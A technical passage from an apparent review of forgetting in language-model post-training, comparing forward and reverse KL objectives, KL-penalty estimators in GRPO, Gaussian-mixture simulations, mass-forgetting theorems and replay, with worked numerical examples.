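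Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show that the tilted target equals a chosen mixture of old and new behaviour if the reward is $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the mixture's probability to the starting model's. A verifier that checks answers and returns 1 or 0 does not provide such a reward. Theories in which RL aims at a mixture that keeps the old behaviour therefore rely on a strong assumption about the reward.

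Both derivations also apply only to prompts in the training data, so neither objective sets a target for any other prompt.

### An objective, a penalty and a yardstick

KL divergence has three roles in this literature, often under the same names.

| Role | Typical formula | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ in SFT, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ in penalised RL | Training minimises it |
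| Penalty | $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$ | Holds the model near its starting point |
| Yardstick | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ | None; researchers compute it to see how far the model moved |

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses "forward KL" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, whereas Tang and Munos (2025) call it "reverse" in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

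Changing the direction of the penalty doesn't turn RL into forward-KL training. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the penalty $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the best distribution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\tau\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not in general the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. In the example with $\tau = 0.5$, the optimum is about (0.71, 0.14, 0.15), so the correct answers again keep their 5:1 ratio. The difference is larger when the penalty is weak. At $\tau = 0.1$ the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.038, over a thousand times what the usual penalty leaves it. That would be a nuisance if the answer were simply wrong, but useful if it were an old behaviour that the new reward happened to ignore.

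### Training without the penalty

Many current RL runs set $\tau$ to zero. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) does so in the GRPO runs that refined some of its teacher models. The tilted target is then undefined, because its formula divides by $\tau$, and $J$ is the expected reward. In the example, every model that avoids the wrong answer scores 1, whether it gives the correct answers equally often or always gives the same one. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the target approaches (0.83, 0.17, 0), the starting model restricted to its correct answers. At exactly zero, the objective doesn't favour that split over any other, and the result depends on the path training takes.

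For a model with one adjustable logit per answer, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the logit of answer $v$ is $\pi(v)\,(r(v) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r])$. At the start, this is 0.20 for the first answer, 0.04 for the second and −0.24 for the third. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the gradient is five times as large for the more likely one. If the model follows this gradient in very small steps until the wrong answer has a probability of 0.01, the two correct answers end up with probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.03, and their ratio grows from 5:1 to 33:1.

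Self-SFT trains on correct responses sampled from the starting model, so its target is (0.83, 0.17, 0). In this small case, minimizing forward KL to self-generated data preserves the ratio between correct answers better than RL without a penalty.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the expected-reward objective. A KL penalty can only oppose that pressure. Yet Chen and colleagues found that GRPO usually had about the same trade-off between gain and drop with or without the penalty. The identity linking RL to reverse KL requires a positive $\tau$, so it can't explain what protected old behaviour in the runs without a penalty.

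### Token-level gradients

The two directions also push on individual tokens differently. Piskorz and colleagues derive the gradients for distillation, in which a student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher $\pi_T$. With the preceding text fixed, let $z_v$ be the student's logit for token $v$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v)-\pi_T(v)\big)\,\nabla_\theta z_v,$$

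$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\Big]\nabla_\theta z_v.$$

In the forward KL gradient, as in SFT, each logit's coefficient lies between −1 and 1. In the reverse KL gradient, each coefficient has the student's probability for that token as a factor, so reverse KL gives the student little push to learn a token that the teacher uses often but the student almost never does.

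Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while the student has nearly lost B and gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The gradient with respect to B's logit is −0.48 for forward KL and −0.045 for reverse KL, so a step on forward KL raises that logit about ten times as much. Once a model has stopped producing an old answer, reverse KL is slow to bring it back, even when the target still includes it.

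Reverse KL can also produce very large gradients. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a probability of one in a million, each reverse KL coefficient has magnitude 3.5, compared with 0.5 for forward KL. As the teacher's probability for that token approaches zero, the reverse KL coefficients grow without limit.

### The source of the responses is a separate choice

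SFT combines forward KL with responses from another source, and RL combines reverse KL with the model's own responses. In distillation, the direction of KL and the source of the responses can be chosen separately. Whichever model wrote the preceding text, the trainer has the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every possible next token and can compute KL in either direction. Piskorz and colleagues tested all four combinations and found that the direction affected task accuracy more than the source did, while forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate.

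Forward KL is usually paired with text written by the teacher, and reverse KL with text written by the student, because of the chain rule for whole responses. With these pairings, adding up the token-level KL gives the KL in the same direction between the two models' distributions over complete responses. Adding up forward KL over student text, or reverse KL over teacher text, generally gives neither the forward nor the reverse KL between those distributions. The usual pairings are also convenient for estimating KL from sampled tokens, since a token drawn from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL and one drawn from the student gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL.

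Even when distillation uses the student's own text and reverse KL, the usual update includes only part of the gradient of the sequence-level divergence. Changing the student's weights changes both its next-token probabilities after a given piece of text and which text it writes. Most implementations treat the sampled text as fixed and ignore the second effect.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and both models choose a or b as the first token with probability 0.5 each. After a they agree on the second token, but after b they differ by a KL of 2. The sequence-level KL is therefore 1, and the student could reduce it by choosing b less often. The full gradient with respect to the logit for b is 0.5. An update that treats the text as fixed puts no gradient on the first token, because the models already agree there. SFT avoids this problem because its example text doesn't depend on the model's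 weights.

### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

No one can sum over every response a language model might give, so RL software estimates the penalty from samples. Two common estimates for a response $y$ sampled from the current model are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}.$$

Both estimators average to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating a correct estimate needn't give a correct gradient, because the distribution of the samples also depends on the weights. The gradient of $k_1$ averages to $\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = 0$, since the probabilities always sum to one. Adding $k_1$ to the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but doesn't, on average, penalise moving away from $\pi_0$.

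Differentiating $k_3$ gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ instead of the intended $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Published pseudocode for GRPO does this. For one-token answers like those in the example, training this way would move the policy toward (0.71, 0.14, 0.15) instead of (0.76, 0.15, 0.08). For longer responses, the update isn't the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence.

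*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares putting each KL estimate in the loss with subtracting it from the reward. An estimate in the reward is just a number that weights the whole response, so the update accounts for changes in what the model writes.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
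| $k_3$ | Wrong gradient, training collapsed | Forward KL at each token, stable training |

Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward performed better than $k_3$ in the loss. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with $\tau = 0.05$, the average relative gain over $k_3$ was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 16% on mathematics and under 4% on the sciences. The correct gradient helped both models, but these results don't show that it reliably protects abilities outside the training task. They do mean that a run described as "GRPO with a KL penalty" may not have used the penalty in the derivation.

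### Whether reverse KL seeks modes

Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that if forward KL covers modes and reverse KL seeks them, one might expect SFT to forget less than RL. It then uses the mode-seeking of reverse KL to explain why RL forgets less. Mode-seeking is a weak explanation of either result if it can explain both.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that whether these labels apply depends on the model being fitted. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL placed the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretched it across both. When they used a model that could set the probability of each outcome separately, minimizing either KL reproduced both peaks. A language model is much closer to this second, more flexible model, at least for a single prompt.

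They argue instead that RL often loses modes because the target already lacks them. A weak penalty concentrates the target on the answers with the highest reward. If correct answers earn equal rewards, their relative probabilities in the target are the same as at the start, so a rare one stays rare relative to the others. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

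The target explains only part of the collapse. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting ratio, so it would never favour 2 over 1. Some runs seem to have settled on 2, which means they didn't reach the optimum. Sampling noise probably contributed, as did the tendency of reward gradients to strengthen whichever answer is currently more likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, but that probability can be far too small to matter, like the 0.00003 in the table above.

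GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that changes the rewards but not the direction of KL. Each good answer gets a bonus of $\tau$ times the log of the ratio of the most likely good answer's starting probability to its own. In the three-answer example with $\tau = 0.5$, the second answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.80 and the target becomes about (0.47, 0.47, 0.05). With this change, the model printed 1 and 2 about equally often in many of the Qwen runs. A developer could similarly raise the reward for an old way of answering, if the model still produces it often enough for training to sample it.

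## A simulation with one old and one new mode

Forgetting depends on the path training takes as well as on its target, because the model starts with old behaviour to lose and training often stops before reaching an optimum. Chen and colleagues simulated that path using bell curves, with each response represented by a single number $y$. The old behaviour is a bell curve on the left, and the new behaviour is a smaller one on the right.

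### The set-up

The ideal result of training is the mixture

$$\pi^*(y) = 0.75\;\mathcal N(-3.0,\,1.0) + 0.25\;\mathcal N(3.5,\,0.7),$$

where the numbers in each bracket are a mean and a standard deviation. The left component is $p_{\text{old}}$, the right one is $p_{\text{new}}$, and the old weight $\alpha$ is 0.75. There are two versions of the model to be trained:

| | One Gaussian | Two components |
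|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $\mathcal N(-3.2, 1.0)$ | $0.75\,\mathcal N(-3.5, 1.0) + 0.25\,\mathcal N(0.5, 0.7)$ |
| Trainable parameters | Mean, standard deviation | Both means, both standard deviations, old weight $\beta$ |
| Learning rate, forward KL | 0.05 | 0.15 or 0.01 |
| Learning rate, reverse KL | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each training step estimates the gradient from 1,000 samples. The samples come from $p_{\text{new}}$ for forward KL and from the current model for reverse KL. A run stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the gain on the new mode reaches 0.9.

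Gain and drop have the same meaning as in the language-model experiments, but with an overlap in place of accuracy. The overlap with the old mode is

$$S_{\text{old}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int \min\{\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}(y),\; \pi_\theta(y)\}\,dy,$$

and $S_{\text{new}}$ is the same with $(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{new}}$ and $1-\alpha$. Each is the share of the target's hump that lies under the model's curve, from 0 to 1. The gain is the rise in $S_{\text{new}}$ during training and the drop is the fall in $S_{\text{old}}$. Chen and colleagues show that the drop is also the increase in total variation distance (half the area between two curves) from the model to $\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}$, divided by $\alpha$.

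The overlap measure does not count excess probability. A single Gaussian exactly on the old mode has all its probability there and an overlap of 1, so it could lose a quarter of that probability before its overlap fell. The two-component model has no such margin, and its old overlap starts at about 0.82 rather than 1 because its old component is half a unit too far left.

The paper does not specify the optimiser, or whether training adjusts the weight and standard deviations directly or through a transformation such as a logarithm. Anyone rebuilding the simulation would have to choose both, and these choices affect how fast each parameter moves.

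### With one Gaussian, forward KL forgets less

When the gain reached 0.9, forward KL had lost 0.64 of the old overlap and reverse KL had lost 0.70. This is what one would expect from the labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking", though the difference is small.

Forward KL forgets less here because it stretches the curve. Its samples all lie near 3.5, far from the starting mean of −3.2. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradients are

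$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[y]-\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\mu)^2]}{\sigma^3}.$$

At the start these are −6.7 and about −44, so the first steps mostly widen the curve. It spreads to the right while its left side still covers part of the old mode. If training continued, the curve would narrow around 3.5 and lose the old mode entirely, but the stopping rule ends training before then.

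Reverse KL puts no comparable pressure on the curve to widen. It takes samples from the model's own curve and moves them towards places where the target is denser. If the target is $p_{\text{new}}$ alone, the gradient for $\sigma$ is $-1/\sigma + \sigma/0.49$, which is positive at $\sigma = 1$. Gradient descent therefore narrows the curve as it moves, and little probability mass stays where the curve started.

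### With two components, reverse KL forgets less

Adding a second component reversed the ranking. At the high learning rate, forward KL reached a gain of 0.9, while the old overlap dropped by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the new component onto the new target and left the old mode almost intact, though the paper gives no figure for this result.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses this result to argue that expecting SFT to forget less "assumes a unimodal policy", whereas language models are multimodal. The second component does matter a great deal. Adding it cut the drop under forward KL from 0.64 to 0.12, although the learning rate also changed. Switching the direction of KL in the one-Gaussian case changed the drop by only 0.06.

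The second component helps forward KL because it is much closer to the new data. At $y = 3.5$, the model's new component is initially about two million times as dense as its old one, so it accounts for nearly all the samples and receives nearly all of the gradient on means and standard deviations. It first widens and then moves right, while the old component keeps its shape and barely moves. But the old component still loses probability, because shifting weight to the new component makes every training sample more likely and there are no samples from the old mode to counteract this. The next section derives how much it loses.

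For reverse KL, the gradient on the mean $m_k$ of a component is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m_k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\text{target}) = w_k\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_k}\!\left[\frac{d}{dy}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\text{target}(y)}\right],$$

where $q_k$ is the component and $w_k$ its weight. Three quarters of the samples initially come from the old component. If the target is the full mixture, the model and the target have almost the same shape there, and the slope inside the brackets is only about −0.5. That gives a gradient of about −0.4, which nudges the old component from −3.5 towards its correct place at −3.0 and fades as it arrives. The old overlap should then rise. The weight $\beta$ also starts at its target value of 0.75, so nothing in the objective calls for moving probability from one mode to the other.

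### Which target reverse KL was given

That explanation requires the target to include the old mode, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. The main text describes both objectives as minimised "with respect to" $p_{\text{new}}$, but the appendix says that training adapts the single Gaussian "toward the same target mixture" and gives the full mixture as the target in the two-component case too.

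According to the figure captions, the forward KL samples come from $p_{\text{new}}$, and the one-Gaussian result confirms this. If the samples had come from the full mixture, the best single Gaussian would have had a mean of about −1.4 and a standard deviation of about 3.0. Its new overlap would have been about 0.41, far short of a gain of 0.9.

The same kind of check can be applied to reverse KL, using the starting models and the gradients above:

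| | Target is $p_{\text{new}}$ only | Target is the full mixture | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Moves to the new mode, drop about 0.99 | Stays on the old mode, gain about 0 | Gain 0.9, drop 0.70 |
| Two components | Old component moves towards the new mode | Old component stays | Old mode almost intact |

A single Gaussian trained with reverse KL to the full mixture could not have learned the new mode. The model starts beside the old mode, where the divergence can fall to $\log(1/0.75) \approx 0.29$, whereas matching the new mode would give $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. No samples would come from near 3.5, so training would shift the mean to −3.0 and stop.

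In the two-component case, reverse KL to $p_{\text{new}}$ alone could not have preserved the old mode. The gradient on the old component's mean would start at about −10.7, compared with −1.5 for the new component, because the old component is heavier and further from the target. The old component would therefore start moving right about seven times as fast as the new one.

The two reported results therefore seem to need different targets, but even different targets do not reproduce every figure. With $p_{\text{new}}$ as the only target, the single Gaussian would have a mean of about 2.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 when it reached the required gain, and almost none of the old overlap would remain. The forward KL figure is also slightly too low, because with the printed settings any single Gaussian whose new overlap is 0.9 has lost at least 0.7 of the old overlap. If the 0.7 in $\mathcal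 N(3.5, 0.7)$ were a variance instead of a standard deviation, a drop of about 0.65 would be possible, but the reverse KL figure would still not fit. Under any of these readings, forward KL causes less forgetting than reverse KL in the one-Gaussian case, as long as both target $p_{\text{new}}$.

The result that Chen and colleagues apply to language models is the two-component one, where the choice of target matters more. If reverse KL targets the full mixture while forward KL trains only on new samples, the methods differ both in the direction of KL and in whether the target includes the old mode. Forward KL to the full mixture would be lowest at that mixture, so its optimum would also keep the old component. Conversely, the gradients above show that sampling from the model does not protect the old mode if the target leaves it out.

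Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, who later proved theorems about the same kind of model, make this asymmetry explicit by defining SFT as forward KL to the new distribution and RL as reverse KL to the mixture. These definitions reasonably describe some real training runs, since a fine-tuning dataset often contains only the new task, and the target of KL-penalised RL is built from the starting model. But with an ordinary reward, the tilted target may not keep the old mode's weight at 0.75. The simulation therefore supports the claim that reverse KL can learn a new mode without disturbing an old one when its target contains both and the model already has a spare component, but not the broader claim that reverse KL forgets less.

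### A lower learning rate and a more distant target

Chen and colleagues also ran forward KL on the two-component model with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.15. The model forgot less but failed to learn the new mode. Reverse KL succeeded at 0.01, so the lower learning rate alone does not explain its advantage.

However, the low-rate run stopped after at most 1,000 steps, so forward KL may only have needed more time, and the paper reports no learning rate between the two it tested. The two objectives also produce gradients of different sizes, so they can train at different speeds even with the same learning rate. A fuller comparison would plot drop against gain over many learning rates and training lengths for both objectives.

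The other variation increases the distance between the model's new component and its target. In the main run, the component starts at 0.5 and the target is at 3.5, a distance of 3. At distances of 4, 5 and 6, the model trained with reverse KL began to forget as well. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL is not immune to forgetting when the new task is very far from anything the model already does.

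They do not explain the mechanism, but the geometry suggests part of it if the target is the full mixture. The target's old and new humps are equally dense at a point between the two modes. Samples to the right of this point are drawn towards the new mode, and most samples to the left are drawn back towards the old one. The point is at about 0.9 in the main run, so even in that run most of the new component's samples initially pull it towards the old mode. The opposing pulls widen the component, which moves more samples to the right of the point.

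About 250 of the 1,000 samples in the first step come from the new component. If the distance grows because the new target moves further right, very few of them land beyond the dividing point:

| Distance to the new target | Dividing point | Samples beyond it, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 70 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.6 | Fewer than 1 |

At a distance of 6, the model almost never produces a response that points towards the new behaviour, which makes the new mode hard to learn. On-policy training has the same weakness when a language model never gives a right answer. This weakness only indirectly explains why the old mode degrades. If the new component widens or drifts back to the left, it starts to overlap the old component, and training on one then also moves the other.

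## How an old mode loses its probability

In the two-component simulation, forward KL barely moved the old component but reduced its weight. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study that loss of weight on its own. They simplify the model so that training can change only the weight, then prove where the weight ends up.

The old and new behaviours are again bell curves, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$, now with the same shape as each other and in any number of dimensions. The separation $\delta$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The target and the model are both mixtures of the two:

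$$\pi^* = \alpha\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{new}}, \qquad \pi_\beta = \beta\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

The model starts with both components exactly right, so it only has to keep them in the right proportion. A training objective exhibits mass forgetting if its best value of $\beta$, written $\beta^*$, is zero. Because this definition is all-or-nothing, an objective with $\beta^* = 0.001$ would not count as mass forgetting, although the resulting model would show its old behaviour only once in a thousand responses.

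### Modes that do not overlap

SFT on a dataset of new examples minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. Suppose that no response could belong to both behaviours. The model then gives each new response $1-\beta$ times the probability that $p_{\text{new}}$ gives it, and the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

This is 1.39 at $\beta = 0.75$, 0.69 at $\beta = 0.5$ and zero at $\beta = 0$, so $\beta^* = 0$. Any probability the model assigns to old responses is unavailable for the training examples.

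If the model's new component is still imperfect, the loss has a second term for that error. This term doesn't depend on $\beta$, so learning the new behaviour well doesn't weaken the gradient that lowers the old weight. The formula doesn't include the old component's accuracy.

### Modes that overlap

Theorem 2.1 of the paper extends the result to overlapping modes. The loss still rises steadily with $\beta$, and its only minimum is at $\beta = 0$, because the model equals $p_{\text{new}}$ only there. This part of the theorem holds for any two different distributions, not only bell curves.

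The theorem also gives the speed of the collapse. Let $\phi = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$ be the logit of the old weight, and let training follow the gradient in infinitely small steps. Then

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\big[r_{\text{old}}(y)\big] - \beta, \qquad r_{\text{old}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,p_{\text{old}}(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}.$$

The responsibility $r_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability, under the model, that response $y$ came from the old component. Its average over the training data is the leakage, the share of new examples attributed to the old component. The second term, $\beta$, is the share of the model's responses that come from the old component. If the two shares were equal, the weight would not change. But the leakage is always smaller than $\beta$ because the training data contain only new behaviour, so the weight always falls.

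For bell curves of the same shape, the leakage has an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\big[r_{\text{old}}(y)\big] \le \frac12\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}}\;e^{-\delta^2/8}.$$

The exponential factor is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of overlap that equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. With $\beta = 0.75$ and $\delta = 4$, the bound on the leakage is $0.5 \times 1.73 \times 0.135 \approx 0.12$, so the logit falls at a rate of at least $0.75 - 0.12 = 0.63$. The actual leakage, computed by numerical integration, is about 0.06, which gives a rate of 0.69. At $\delta = 2$ the bound is 0.53, so the guaranteed rate is only 0.22.

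### The collapse takes time

When the modes don't overlap, the leakage is zero and the old weight follows

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \beta(1-\beta)\,\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -\beta^2(1-\beta).$$

Solving this from a starting weight of 0.75 gives:

| Old weight $\beta$ | Loss on new data | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,007 |

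One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps of ordinary gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.01, the old mode's weight falls to 0.1 after about 1,200 steps and to 0.01 after about 10,400. Overlap slows the collapse further, because leakage partly offsets the downward push.

The slow tail comes from training the logit. If gradient descent adjusted $\beta$ directly, the weight would hit zero in about half a unit of time. The logit version is closer to a language model, which computes its probabilities from logits.

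A training run can therefore stop a long way from its optimum. A developer who stops when 90% of responses show the new behaviour has a model with an old weight of $\beta = 0.1$, and a second round on the same data would reduce it further. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, forward KL had reduced the old mode's overlap by 0.12 when training stopped. If the old component kept its position and shape, that corresponds to an old weight of about 0.6, which the formula reaches after roughly one unit of time. So the mild forgetting in the simulation could be an early stage of the total forgetting in the theorem.

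### Whether the direction of KL is responsible

The theorem concerns forward KL, and the paper contrasts it with a result for reverse KL, where the best weight is $\alpha$ and the old mode survives. The two results also have different targets, $p_{\text{new}}$ for forward KL and the full mixture for reverse KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that reverse KL protects old behaviour, but the difference in targets could also explain why the old mode survives.

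Separating the two choices gives four cases:

| | Target is new behaviour only | Target is the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL(target ‖ model) | $\beta^* = 0$ | $\beta^* = \alpha$ |
| Reverse KL(model ‖ target) | $\beta^* = 0$ | $\beta^* = \alpha$ |

The direction makes no difference to the optimum, because this model can match both targets exactly.

The paper contains a proof of every case. The one case it doesn't discuss, reverse KL to new behaviour only, follows from a theorem in its appendix that extends mass forgetting to a family of divergences. Each divergence in the family is defined by a convex function $f$, and $f(t) = t - 1 - \log t$ gives reverse KL.

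With a new-only target, reverse KL penalises the old mode more than forward KL does. At $\beta = 0.75$ and $\delta = 4$, forward KL is about 1.3 and reverse KL is about 5.5, because three quarters of the model's responses fall where the target has almost no probability. If the modes didn't overlap at all, reverse KL would be infinite for any $\beta$ above zero.

Theorem 2.1 therefore shows that training towards a distribution without the old behaviour removes that behaviour, even from a model that represents it perfectly, but it doesn't show that forward KL is the cause. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that one on-policy reward objective sends $\beta$ to zero when its KL penalty is too weak, so sampling responses from the model isn't enough to prevent the collapse. When Piskorz and colleagues trained language models towards the same teacher with forward and reverse KL, forgetting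 varied with the learning rate rather than the direction of the KL.

The direction of the KL can still matter before training reaches the optimum, since reverse KL is slow to restore a nearly lost mode. If the target is the mixture with $\alpha = 0.75$, the modes don't overlap and the old mode's weight has fallen to 0.01, forward KL raises that weight's logit at a rate of 0.74 and reverse KL at 0.06. The direction also matters when the model can't match its target, as with the single bell curve in the simulation, and it affects how the old component itself moves.

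The paper pairs reverse KL with the mixture because the tilted target of KL-penalised RL inherits the old mode from the starting model. But that target equals the desired mixture only for a specially chosen reward. Suppose the starting model puts a weight of 0.95 on the old mode and the desired mixture puts 0.75 on it. The reward for a new response must then exceed the reward for an old one by $\log\frac{0.25}{0.05} - \log\frac{0.75}{0.95} \approx 1.85$ times $\tau$, which is 0.09 at $\tau = 0.05$. A verifier that gives 1 to new responses and 0 to old ones creates a gap of 1, which leaves almost no old behaviour in the target.

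### Replay changes the target of SFT

If SFT loses old behaviour because its data contains no target for it, adding examples of that behaviour to the data can fix the problem. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls this method, known as replay, the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe, in which developers adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, by mixing their new data with some of the model's original post-training data and with responses that the unmodified model had written.

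In the two-mode model, suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples come from $p_{\text{old}}$ and the rest from $p_{\text{new}}$. The data are now a mixture that the model can match exactly, so forward KL has its minimum at $\beta^* = \lambda$. Without overlap, the equation for the logit becomes

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \lambda - \beta,$$

which pushes the weight down when it is above $\lambda$ and up when it is below. The model ends up with as much old behaviour as the data contain. To keep an old weight of 0.75, three quarters of the examples would have to be old.

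Mixing in the old behaviour on the model's side works differently. Suppose a company answers 20% of requests with a frozen copy of the old model and the rest with the new one, and trains the new one so that the combined system fits new data. If the trained model starts at $\beta = 0.75$, the system as a whole starts with an old weight of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$. Training still drives $\beta$ to zero, and the system's old weight falls to 0.2. That floor comes entirely from the frozen copy, and the trained model has kept nothing. (Under reverse KL to the mixture, replay leaves the optimum alone and helps only with sampling.)

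### One per cent of pretraining data

Experiments suggest that far less replay is enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text and then fine-tuned them on 12 narrower domains, such as legal text, email and mathematics. They varied the amount of new data from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining data in the mix from 0 to 5%, which made 1,500 runs in all. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in loss on pretraining text, and they fitted it with the formula

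$$\text{rise in loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\,b}}{\big((1+B\lambda)\,N\big)^{a}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of new tokens, and the other constants depend on the domain. Larger models forget less, and larger fine-tuning sets cause more forgetting because training on them lasts longer. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the model's size by $1 + B\lambda$. The constant $B$ runs from 263 for legal text to 9,135 for mathematics, so replay with 1% pretraining data is equivalent to making the model 3.6 to 92 times as large.

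The fitted formula supports a large reduction in forgetting from 1% replay, not the complete protection claimed in the paper's abstract, which states that 1% "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set". At $\lambda = 0.01$, the formula's first term falls by about half for Wikipedia and by 96% for mathematics, while $E$, which is about 0.05, remains. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the published constants imply a rise in pretraining loss of roughly 0.7 without replay and 0.2 with it. Replay barely reduced performance on the new domain. The old text does need variety, though. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pretraining tokens in long runs, the model overfitted to the repeated tokens and forgot more.

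This seems to contradict the two-mode model, in which 1% of old data preserves an old weight of only 0.01. The results differ partly because Bethune and colleagues evaluated each model at its lowest validation loss on the new domain, before training had finished, but mainly because pretraining loss is barely sensitive to mass forgetting.

Suppose a model begins each document by choosing between old and new kinds of text, and the probability of the old kind has fallen from 1 to 0.01. The loss on an old document rises by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, nearly all of it in the opening words. After that, the model can tell from the context what kind of document it is and predict the rest as well as ever. Averaged over the 1,024-token sequences in these experiments, the rise is 0.0045 per token, far less than the measured rises. The experiments show that a little replay preserves the model's ability to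 continue old text. One would test the two-mode prediction by counting how often the model chooses the old behaviour on prompts where both are possible.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) deliberately exclude mass forgetting from their measurements in *Forgetting in Language Models*. In their experiments with small models, every sequence starts with a marker that identifies its source. Without this marker, they explain, the model would have no indication of which kind of text to produce, and its pretraining loss would rise even if it had forgotten nothing.

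### Newer tests of replay

Developers often don't have the original pretraining data to use for replay, but Marek and colleagues found that text written by the starting model works just as well. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with one billion parameters, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tracked its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. For replay, they used either text the model produced from an empty prompt or a public corpus in place of Llama's unpublished data.

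The outcome depended on the training objective used on the replayed text. A penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which keeps the model's predictions on that text close to those of the starting model, almost eliminated forgetting with either source. Ordinary next-token training on the substitute corpus made forgetting worse than no replay at all. This may be because, as in the two-mode model, replay preserves $p_{\text{old}}$ only if the examples come from $p_{\text{old}}$, and a substitute corpus is a third distribution that the fine-tuned model must also learn. The penalty is a forward KL with the starting model as its target, so this experiment also shows that forward KL can protect old behaviour when the target includes it.

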